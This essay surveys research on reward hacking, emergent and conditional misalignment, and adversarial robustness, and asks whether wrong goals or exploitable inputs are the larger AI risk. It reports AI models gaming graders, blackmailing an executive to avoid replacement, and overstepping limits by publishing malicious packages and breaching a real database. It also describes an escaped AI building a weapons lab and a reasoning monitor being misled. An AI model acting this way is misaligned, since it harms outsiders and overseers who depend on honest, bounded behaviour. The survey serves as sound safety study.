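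Greenblatt defended the online version. Suppose the main model learns to flatter because the reward model overrates flattery. People then see flattering answers among those they compare and mark them down, and the updated reward model stops overrating them. The main model may learn to exploit another error, but people will correct that one too. The reward model never becomes robust to every input, but its scores only need to be accurate for answers the current model is likely to give. On this view, weak robustness means developers need more human judgments, but it doesn't make the trained model less safe.

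Like Christiano's regret bound, the argument treats each mistake as training data and assumes a low-stakes setting. Greenblatt also assumed that the main model can't fool the people who judge it. He expected the number of extra human judgments needed to stay manageable, since larger models seemed to learn more from each one and companies had strong commercial reasons to improve this further. He thought that anyone still worried about the number would probably achieve more by working directly on reducing it than by researching robustness.

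Adam Gleave, who had co-written the essay, accepted much of this. He agreed that the reward model's robustness doesn't matter in itself if the main model ends up behaving well. But he thought the amount of human feedback required might grow exponentially. Suppose the number of exploits doubles with each step up in a model's abilities. Twenty steps would multiply people's work by about a million if they had to correct every exploit separately, but perhaps only by twenty if each correction also fixed many similar errors. If the work did grow exponentially, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people judge every answer.

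Gleave saw no reason to expect the good case. Researchers had deliberately trained models on adversarial examples for years without making them robust, and RLHF trains on such examples only as a side effect. He also expected RLHF to need more feedback in the future. It had mostly brought out abilities that a model had already learned from human text, but teaching a model to outperform people would take far more training, and the model might exploit its reward model before people had given enough feedback.

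When Greenblatt pressed him, he said his main concern was what happens after training rewards bad behavior by mistake. A model that starts out harmless and is only ever rewarded for good behavior may well stay harmless as it becomes more capable. But rewarding bad behavior even for a while could train a component of the model that works against its developers. Once the developers notice and stop rewarding the behavior, further training might remove that component, or might make it harder to detect.

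Greenblatt thought failures of this kind would be benign. A model that had exploited its reward model would just be less useful. The problem would also show up early, because exploiting a reward model doesn't require a clever system, and companies would then have a strong reason to fix it.

Gleave proposed a way to avoid rewarding the wrong behavior at all. Developers would train a model on the current reward model, collect human feedback on the result, discard that model, and train again from the earlier version with an improved reward model. They would move on only when people approved of the outcome. He expected this to need much more feedback than ordinary RLHF, and suggested measuring the difference to estimate the burden of weak robustness.

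In a later discussion, Gleave came to mostly agree with Greenblatt that for the simplest kind of RLHF, weak robustness amounts to a need for more data. At worst, the model would jump from one exploit to the next and be useless, but probably not very dangerous. He said his concern about lasting effects on the model was not central to his view. He still thought the amount of data needed could be enormous, and he doubted Greenblatt's claim that the argument extended to scalable oversight. If people can't judge the work, they can't correct the helper's errors. A helper could perhaps learn to flag such cases as uncertain, but detecting adversarial examples is also an unsolved problem.

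### A penalty for moving away from the base model

Both men thought RLHF might depend less on robustness because developers limit how far training can change a model. They start from a base model π₀, which gives answer y with probability π₀(y), and look for a new model π that maximizes

E[r̂(y)] − λ·D, where D = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first term is the new model's average score from the reward model r̂. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the base model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model always gives an answer that the base model gave half the time, D is log 2, or about 0.7 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If the base model gave that answer one time in a million, D is 13.8 nats.

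The best model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r̂(y)/λ). An exploit that the base model would produce one time in a million therefore has to score about 13.8λ more than ordinary answers to become as common as all of them together. So the penalty can make up for a reward model's errors if they are not too large and the base model would rarely produce the answers that exploit them.

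In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimization moves a language model away from its base model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments, then optimized a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores. Since the gold model defined each answer's true value, they could see when the smaller models' scores stopped tracking that value.

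The true value rose at first and later fell, even as the scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues called this overoptimization. With d = √D, the true gain from reinforcement learning was approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how much the model gains before errors dominate, and β reflects how strongly the errors reduce the true value. The gain is largest at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero when d = 7.4. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which the team interpreted as greater robustness.

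Gao and colleagues think this decline occurs because training pushes the model toward answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if long answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length even after longer answers stop being better. Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores could not produce this decline, as the optimizer's curse example showed.

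In their experiments, a KL penalty stopped the model earlier along the same curve without raising the curve, so ending the training sooner would have worked equally well. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Fresh feedback does better, at least on paper. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. The formula then becomes

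R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Each round starts a new curve, so k rounds that each stop at the peak gain k times as much as one round. This is a mathematical version of Greenblatt's argument. It assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add together, and Gao and colleagues expected it to break down when the rounds became too short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF, again with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank with each round, as Greenblatt would expect, but it never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the base model in each round was the most robust approach, although it limited how much the model could improve. This is similar to Gleave's proposal, and the result suggests he was right about both its safety and its drawback.

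Developers can also do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model directly on the human comparisons, and Greenblatt argued that this should remove Gleave's concern about RLHF entirely. Gleave suspected that the reward model's errors would persist in an implicit form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports Gleave's suspicion. It found that DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, and that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits their results well.

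### When errors have heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty is enough depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function, as with the sizes of stock-market crashes. The paper proves that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model.

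Suppose that, with probability 1/t³, the base model gives an answer whose score is too high by more than t. Scores that are too high by more than 1,000 then occur one time in a billion. If a new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model, its average score is at least 10 higher, and its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.15 nats. Another model gives answers whose scores are too high by more than a million, but only one time in 100,000. Its average score also rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Almost all of its answers are the same as before, so people get almost no benefit from the higher score.

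This strategy fails when errors follow a bell curve, because extreme errors are much rarer. Raising the average of a standard bell curve by 10 requires at least 50 nats, however the model does it. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true value grow without limit.

Real errors probably depend on true value, which may be why Gao and colleagues saw a decline. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to mediocre answers, even though no error is heavy-tailed.

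To find out which kind of errors real reward models make, Kwa and colleagues examined two models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens found adversarial examples for the larger model, but the base model would almost never have written them. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the base model and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The reward model was therefore not robust, but exploiting its weaknesses would have gained little in training that penalized this divergence.

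However, the search could not cover every string, and some exploits are ordinary English. A language model might easily write the empty sentence that earned full marks from the Qwen grader. A KL penalty gives much less protection against exploits like that one than against gibberish.

Developers can also cap the scores, which removes heavy tails. This works if extreme scores are always errors, but some real outcomes are extreme. A trading system with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a loss at the cap. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain RLHF's success so far, and that future reward signals may have heavier-tailed errors.

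### How much feedback is enough

Gleave's exponential growth does occur in at least one setting. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a model can gain from M comparisons if it may move at most K nats from its base. In their simplified model, the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain can't exceed

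σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the base model brings no more benefit, so the number of comparisons has to grow exponentially with K.

If p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ. A million comparisons raise that limit to 5.4σ, only 38% more, and doubling it from 3.9σ would take about eight trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest true gain grew roughly as the formula predicts, although a slightly different formula fit almost as well.

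These results support Gleave less than they first appear to. In this setting, the comparisons contain too little information about people's preferences, so the bound applies however developers use them, even with a better way of training reward models. The comparisons were also fixed in advance, whereas Greenblatt's argument depends on choosing new ones in response to what the model does. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

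Theory does not yet settle how much online feedback helps. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the amount of data guaranteed to be enough for earlier online methods still grows exponentially with some features of the model. These methods may need far less data in practice.

The best practical evidence favors Greenblatt. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an online method that updates both the reward model and the language model as new human judgments arrive. The method uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose what to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 judgments, it matched an offline method that had 200,000. Extrapolating from this result, the team expects a million online judgments to match a billion offline ones. The team achieved the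 measured gain by working directly on data efficiency, as Greenblatt had recommended.

Using data a thousand times more efficiently may still improve quality only modestly. If the formula from Aouad and colleagues holds for offline training with p = 1, a billion comparisons allow a gain only about 21% larger than a million do. Better use of feedback greatly reduces the data needed for today's training, but it doesn't show that feedback can be enough for models that move much further from their base.

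Direct work on robustness also improves RLHF. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find poor, unusual answers that a reward model overrates. It found such answers even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and adding them to the training data reduced reward hacking and made later training more stable. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that language models trained on robust reward models stayed closer to their base models and outperformed those trained on ordinary ones. But more intense adversarial training made no significant further difference. These results don't contradict Greenblatt, who never denied that robustness saves data but doubted that it was the best way to do so.

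### Programs in place of reward models

Developers now do much of their training without a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by running the model's code on tests, and rewards the answers that pass. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), this method has driven the recent progress of reasoning models.

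In 2023, Greenblatt told Gleave that if human feedback were really too expensive, it should lose out to less safe methods with cheaper rewards, such as heavy training on automatically measured outcomes. Developers have since adopted that kind of training on a large scale. But they had reason to do so whatever human feedback cost, because a program can check arithmetic or code more reliably than most people can, so the shift doesn't prove Gleave right.

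RLVR changes what robustness requires because a checking program's errors are often ordinary bugs, while a reward model's errors are spread through millions or billions of parameters. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for these bugs before training by fuzzing the checker, or feeding it many unusual answers to find ones it wrongly accepts. For example, a checker might accept a program that prints the expected output without computing the required function. Once developers find such a bug, they can fix it permanently.

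However, a checking program doesn't learn from the model's latest answers. In online RLHF, people can notice a new exploit, whereas a program will keep rewarding it until somebody changes the code. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some answers for correctness and using the results to adjust training. In simple simulated decision problems, this reduced hacking and increased the number of correct answers. The audits serve the same purpose as fresh human feedback in Greenblatt's argument.

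Models do exploit these checkers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes models that were supposed to infer a general rule from examples but often just listed each example's label. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested 4-billion-parameter models on a task where the exact true reward was available for every answer. In every repetition, training with an overly lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training on the true reward itself, and the difference was statistically significant in most repetitions. A second lenient checker with a different design led to even worse hacking.

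Many tasks also have parts that no program can check. A program can confirm that an answer has three paragraphs, but not that it is helpful. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier researchers dealt with this by adding a learned reward model or a language model that judges whether the answer does what the user meant. This brings back the learned graders that RLVR had replaced, and the question of how robust they must be.

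### When reward hacking spreads

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR creates hacking or only reveals it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two groups of results. In one, training works despite a checker's errors, and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies the hacking.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how both can happen. A model could earn reward either by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by exploiting the code that tested the solution. Reinforcement learning did not lead base models to hack almost every time. But when about 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed cheating, large models reached a hacking rate of nearly 100% within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. They also cheated on other coding tests, though they had not been trained to cheat on them.

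This experiment is evidence against Greenblatt's view that such failures are benign. Cheating only on arithmetic puzzles makes a model bad at those puzzles, but a model that also cheats in other work can mislead people who rely on it. The experiment also supports Gleave's worry about mistakes early in training, since a small amount of bad behavior changed what the model later learned. Still, cheating on more tests is much less serious than working against its developers.

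Anthropic published stronger evidence in November 2025, reporting that reward hacking learned in production training generalized into broader misalignment. *Wrong the Same Way* cites this study among the results on amplification. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalizes widely. If so, exploited graders account for a larger share of the risk from wrong goals than Greenblatt assumed, which strengthens the argument for making graders robust. Gleave had come to treat that argument as secondary.

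Greenblatt's position still holds in a narrower form. He was defending reward models that people keep correcting, while the recent studies mostly concern automatic checkers. He also raised the possibility that a model might learn to lie by first practicing on its reward model, and asked for an argument that this would happen. His prediction that hacking would appear early, in systems that are not especially clever, has held up well. But the commercial pressure he counted on has not eliminated hacking, and researchers were still documenting new cases in November 2026.

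Which of them is right depends on what remains in a model after people correct an exploit. If quick correction reliably removes the habit and everything that developed from it, a weak reward model mainly costs money, as Greenblatt argued. But if correction only teaches the model to cheat where nobody is checking, developers need graders robust enough to keep the habit from forming.

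## 2023 onward: are wrong goals a larger risk than exploitable inputs?

A model that learns bad goals in training can do harm without anyone attacking it. Some skeptics therefore think researchers should worry mostly about AI systems' goals and much less about the inputs that fool them.

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that a jailbreak is itself a method of control, in reply to people who had cited jailbreaks as evidence that AI systems are hard to control. If a developer trains a chatbot never to insult anyone and a user's prompt gets it to insult people, the chatbot is doing what the user asked. Pope compared this to ping-pong, where the ball keeps changing direction because two people keep hitting it. On this view, a successful jailbreak shows that a model is easy to steer and is not evidence of a hostile aim.

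The researcher Sam Marks disagreed in a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). The developer wanted a model that would never say racist things, whatever the input, but a little pressure made it say them. Marks concluded that the developer had failed to align the model, even if the attacker had succeeded. Another commenter replied that a person still has to carry out the jailbreak, so a human remains in control. This is true, but that person may want to use the model to harm others.

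*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that people who fear extinction never relied on jailbreaks, because their concern is highly capable systems with the wrong goals. It argues that a system with almost any goal could work out that it needs a high score in training, and that training would then improve its performance without changing the goal. In the original essay, Belrose and Pope expected training to remove a secret plan, since the parts of the network that supported it could be used to raise the score instead. They thought AI would be easy to align as well as control, so skeptics who consider wrong goals the larger risk accept only half of their essay.

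In a forum debate about misuse, one participant gave reasons to fear an escaped AI more than a person who misuses one. The person has to ask the right questions, avoid detection and solve any problems the AI can't. An escaped AI could supply the skill and persistence itself. For instance, it might earn money, gather followers and have them build a weapons laboratory over six months. A company that notices serious misuse can restrict access to its model, but it may be unable to shut down an AI running in data centers that nobody has found.

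The comparison assumes that the attacker gets only answers from a chatbot. Someone who hijacks an autonomous agent also gets its skill and persistence, so the difference between the two risks shrinks as agents become more capable. Some difference remains because the attacker has to keep control of the agent, while a misaligned system can pursue wrong goals without an attacker.

### Four cases

A system can have wrong goals, exploitable inputs, both or neither.

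| | Robust | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | It does what its designers intend, even under attack. Honest mistakes and bad instructions from its owners can still cause harm. | It behaves well until an attacker finds an input that works, and then it serves the attacker. |
| Misaligned | It pursues the wrong goal with no attacker, and people can't easily trick it into revealing or abandoning that goal. | It pursues the wrong goal, and outsiders can redirect it. Its overseers may be able to use the same weaknesses to expose or stop it. |

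The skeptics focus on the bottom row. They argue that making a misaligned system robust doesn't change its goal and removes a way to stop it.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treated systems that are aligned but exploitable as a lesser concern. But it also considered that even superintelligent systems might stay exploitable. AI systems might then keep exploiting one another until order broke down, settle into a standoff like the one between nuclear powers, or agree to modify themselves so that none would exploit another.

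The table leaves out the helpers, which a misaligned main system might fool. A commenter on *Some quick thoughts* made this point about a plan to have language models review a superhuman AI's proposals. The AI could misrepresent a proposal's consequences or word the proposal so that it jailbreaks the reviewer. Making the reviewers robust therefore helps against wrong goals, even though making the main system robust may not.

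### Exploitable inputs as an asset

One reader of the FAR.AI essay suggested that adversarial examples could be used against dangerous AI. An AI that has secretly broken into a server might struggle to hide this if it also has to talk to people trying to jailbreak it. Armies might also design camouflage that fools hostile AI systems, though the reader thought fighting robot armies this way sounded implausible.

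Suppose that 10% of advanced systems have wrong goals and would cause a catastrophe if nobody could trick them, and that attackers would cause a catastrophe with 1% of the aligned systems if those were exploitable. Making every system robust would then prevent catastrophes from 0.9% of all systems (1% of the 90% that are aligned). But it would do more harm than good if people could otherwise have used the weaknesses to stop more than 9% of the misaligned systems (9% of 10% is also 0.9%).

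The reader still guessed that the benefits of robustness outweigh the drawbacks. The ideal might be an AI that resists almost every attack but has a few secret weaknesses. But people would need those weaknesses most after AI systems began retraining themselves without permission, and by then the systems might have removed them.

Gleave agreed that weaknesses in the main system can be desirable, although criminals or other misaligned AIs might also exploit them. He thought such weaknesses might be acceptable in a system that people keep disconnected from the outside world and use to build a safer successor. Designers might also plant a weakness that is practically impossible to find without knowing how they made it. But he expected advanced systems to make themselves robust if robustness is achievable, so the period when a system is dangerous enough to need such tests but weak enough to fail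 them might be short. He thought the tests could still give an early warning.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, observed a mild version of this advantage in 2026. When it questioned a model about harm the model might have caused, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also found the answers inconsistent, so they suggest possible harm but don't prove it.

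A developer can change a model's behavior without leaving it open to everyone's jailbreaks, for example by retraining it. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes authorized steerability, which lets builders reliably get the behavior they intend, from unauthorized steerability, which lets attackers get behavior the builders forbid. Safety requires the first, and security requires preventing the second. These requirements are hardest to reconcile in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. For other models, the best argument for leaving weaknesses in place is that the developer might lose the ability to retrain the system, but a weakness would also be hardest to preserve in that situation.

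### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

If wrong goals are the larger danger, there should be evidence that models misbehave when no one asks them to. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and offered dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

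Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen model. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Because the flawed code was much the same in the educational version, Betley and colleagues attributed the effect to the apparent intent behind the code.

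The test questions were innocent, so nobody was jailbreaking the models when they misbehaved. But the researchers had trained the models on bad examples, and most of the answers were still acceptable. The tests also scored single answers, and a model that praises a dictator in one answer may be imitating a certain kind of speaker without having a goal it would pursue over many steps.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a speaker inside a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model processed the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing them as careful. Since the text was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences followed similar patterns across four unrelated topics, before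 the model had received any harmful training.

Nadaf then removed these patterns from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random patterns changed nothing. Adding the patterns to a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that fine-tuning brings out something the model already contains. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which may be why the broad misbehavior did not appear.

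Nadaf's experiments also complicate the original explanation, because presenting the insecure code as educational gave no protection, at least in this model. Fine-tuning on the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while fine-tuning on the educational version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens internal features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening individual features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting the features in misaligned models returned those models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If jailbreaks and harmful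 training activate some of the same features, bad inputs and bad motives may not be sharply separate inside a model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used each model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was to that data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's response tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Prompts that told a model to act evil produced no such pattern.

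They also rewrote training data as code or as requests for advice without changing the content. The versions whose format differed more from the test questions caused about half as much misalignment on average. In one model, removing an internal pattern associated with the misalignment caused by insecure code even worsened the misalignment caused by bad medical advice. Their correlations come from the best-performing layer of each network, and their AI judge's scores matched human scores only moderately, so −0.73 is probably not a precise estimate.

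The two accounts are partly compatible. Nadaf's main intervention used bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found shared patterns among models trained on advice. They disagree about models trained on code, which Nadaf found to share the common pattern and Li and colleagues found to be different. Neither result shows a model pursuing a settled goal in every situation. If misbehavior fades as prompts become less like the harmful training data, it depends on the input even without an attacker.

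### Misalignment that needs a cue

A developer who discovers harmful training data might dilute it with good examples, or train the model further on good examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies in *Conditional misalignment* and found that they can hide the problem.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes that were safe except for those for fish dishes, 20% of the total, which contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

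Another experiment mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the standard test found misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1. When the team told the models to answer in a format used for Python code, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%, even with only 20% insecure code in the training data. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior also passed the standard test but failed when the prompt included a coding cue.

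Suppose that one real request in a thousand contains the cue, the model misbehaves on 22.3% of those, and it never misbehaves otherwise. A test with 1,000 random requests has about an 80% chance of finding nothing wrong, but someone who knows the cue can get a misaligned answer more than one time in five. The bad disposition comes from training, but it appears as a worst-case failure, so testers need to search for its cue much as they search for jailbreaks.

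Developers can also try inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompts that the bad behavior is acceptable, to keep the model from learning to misbehave without permission. It worked on the standard tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts worded like the added statement brought the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers or including written reasoning usually reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The team also found that the educational code from the original study could cause misalignment in GPT-4.1 if the test prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

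These experiments were small and artificial, and the remedies did reduce misbehavior. But harmful examples in real training data are also likely to be mixed with many good ones, and the harm can start without deliberately harmful examples. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) followed up on Anthropic's finding that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment.

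### Agents that cause harm without an attacker

A model's answer to a question is weaker evidence of its goals than its actions over many steps. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers as agents in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model handling company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many models tried to blackmail him. No attacker asked for this, but Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself or its assigned goal. The tests show that models may take harmful actions when they have few other options, but the results are weaker evidence of what models would do in ordinary work.

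In 2026, Anthropic examined four real incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

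The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. It found an email service that would let it open an account on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install Python software. It then published three versions of a malicious package, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

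Anthropic tested whether that stated belief explained the model's actions. It restarted the model from various points in the transcript, edited to give clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The prompt's false statement about internet access therefore does not fully explain the model's behavior. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

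Authorization had more effect on another model, Claude Opus 4.7. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. A third model stopped as soon as it realized its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

These incidents support the skeptics, because serious harm occurred without a hostile input. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had secret goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempts to evade oversight. The prompts had told the models to attack something without specifying which systems were off limits. The models were closer to being too willing to finish a job than to pursuing a plan of their own, but this still counts as a wrong goal because it harmed the owner of the database.

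In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models always first wrote, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so their results may be weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

The Mythos 5 case also involved an exploitable helper, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested the monitor and found that it would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Biased reasoning can mislead an overseer in this way even if the model isn't trying to deceive it.

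### What hijacking does to an aligned agent

Critics of the view that wrong goals are the larger risk reply that an agent's good goals may not matter once someone else controls what it does. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether models that normally behave well would stay aligned on the worst inputs an attacker could construct. They tried to make models produce specific toxic words by changing up to 30 tokens of text. The best attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a LLaMA model with no safety training and only 8% on Vicuna, a version with such training.

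This looked encouraging for alignment training, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attacks could reliably find inputs that work. They built cases in which they knew a successful input existed, and the attacks still failed to find it. Vicuna's low score could therefore reflect weak attacks. When they attacked models that also accept images, small changes to the pixels could make the models produce whatever harmful text they chose.

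"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" (2023) notes that if a sufficiently advanced model must be aligned to avoid an existential catastrophe, making it misaligned even once could be "devastating." This holds only if a single failure is enough to cause irreversible harm. The paper's experiments checked for toxic words, and getting a model to swear is very different from giving it a lasting hostile goal. But a hijacked agent that can move money or change software may not need a lasting goal to cause irreversible harm, because a few minutes of obeying an attacker could be enough.

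In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) includes adversarial robustness in his definition of alignment. He wants AI systems to have "robust reasonable compliance" rather than a love of humanity. Such a system follows a detailed specification to the letter where it is clear, and elsewhere follows its spirit as ordinary people would understand it, much as a jury might. It must do so even if adversaries supply part of its input.

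Barak thinks this matters more for agents than for chatbots. He argues that a hostile chatbot user could at worst get information that was also available online, while an agent takes in material from many parties whose interests conflict. He expects attacks to move from academic papers into the real world and do significant damage, and he adds that nobody yet knows how to achieve robust compliance. He also doesn't expect an AI scientist to remove the problem, since it would browse the web and import other people's software, giving attackers ways in. Gleave's disconnected system might avoid some of these attacks, but it would lack many of the resources researchers use.

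Barak's definition also changes what counts as a failure. In a later essay, *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, he writes that an aligned system should obey the right people, but need not be incapable of carrying out harmful instructions. A jailbreak is then a failure of alignment because the wrong person overrode the specification. This view is close to Marks's objection to Belrose and Pope, and it makes robustness to unauthorized instructions part of alignment by definition.

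Definitions can't show which danger is larger, though. Barak accepts that someone could write a specification telling an AI to do as much harm as possible, and that a robustly compliant system would follow it. His approach also rules out an AI that disobeys a disastrous order for moral reasons. He thinks this is a worthwhile trade, partly because some of the worst misalignment so far involves models that pretend to be aligned to serve what they treat as higher values. Someone with less trust in the people writing the specifications may prefer a system with good values of its own, and would then worry more about getting those values right.

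### Whether the same research reduces both risks

Some research helps with only one of the two problems, wrong goals or exploitable inputs. A filter that blocks hostile messages won't stop a model from giving a dangerous answer to a harmless one. Clearer instructions about which systems are off limits might have prevented some of the damage in Anthropic's exercises, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who can override instructions.

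Other work serves both purposes. Searching for inputs that cause harmful behavior can find jailbreaks and hidden dispositions, if testers try innocent prompts as well as suspicious ones. If models learn wrong goals by exploiting a grader's errors during training, more robust graders would reduce that risk. Gleave listed two other ways training on human feedback could fail: people might reward the wrong thing, or the model might learn to pursue something other than its reward. A robust grader would not fix either problem, but he saw no strong reason to rank either far above a faulty reward model.

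Adversarial search is also limited when testers can't fake the cue. *Some quick thoughts* argues that a superintelligent AI might behave well until it could verify that it was in the real world and able to take over. If so, no test prompt would reveal its goal, and researchers would need to detect the goal by examining the model's internals or prevent it from forming. The experiments by Nadaf and by Vetter and colleagues are early steps toward this, but they deal with dispositions that researchers had deliberately created, and Nadaf found that editing the model after training did not remove them.

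The skeptics are right that robustness to attackers would not fix a system that pursues a bad goal everywhere. But the misbehavior researchers have measured so far depends heavily on context, such as a format borrowed from code or an exercise that looks like a simulation. If the wrong goals of more capable systems appear in ordinary use, developers can find them without an adversary's methods, and resistance to jailbreaks is a separate and perhaps smaller concern. If those goals appear only under rare conditions, the two risks can't be separated, because looking for wrong goals is itself a search for worst-case inputs.

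## 2023 onward: can layers of protection make up for a model that can be fooled?

Attackers usually have to reach a deployed model through the company that runs it, which can check who its users are, watch what they ask and close their accounts. Some skeptics therefore argue that a company can prevent serious misuse even if people can jailbreak all its models. Their argument relies on defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if they all fail.

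### When a robust model is worth its cost

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) made an early version of this argument for ordinary businesses, such as a bank that uses a classifier to detect fraud. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a business should use one only if the attacks it stops would cost more than the extra mistakes.

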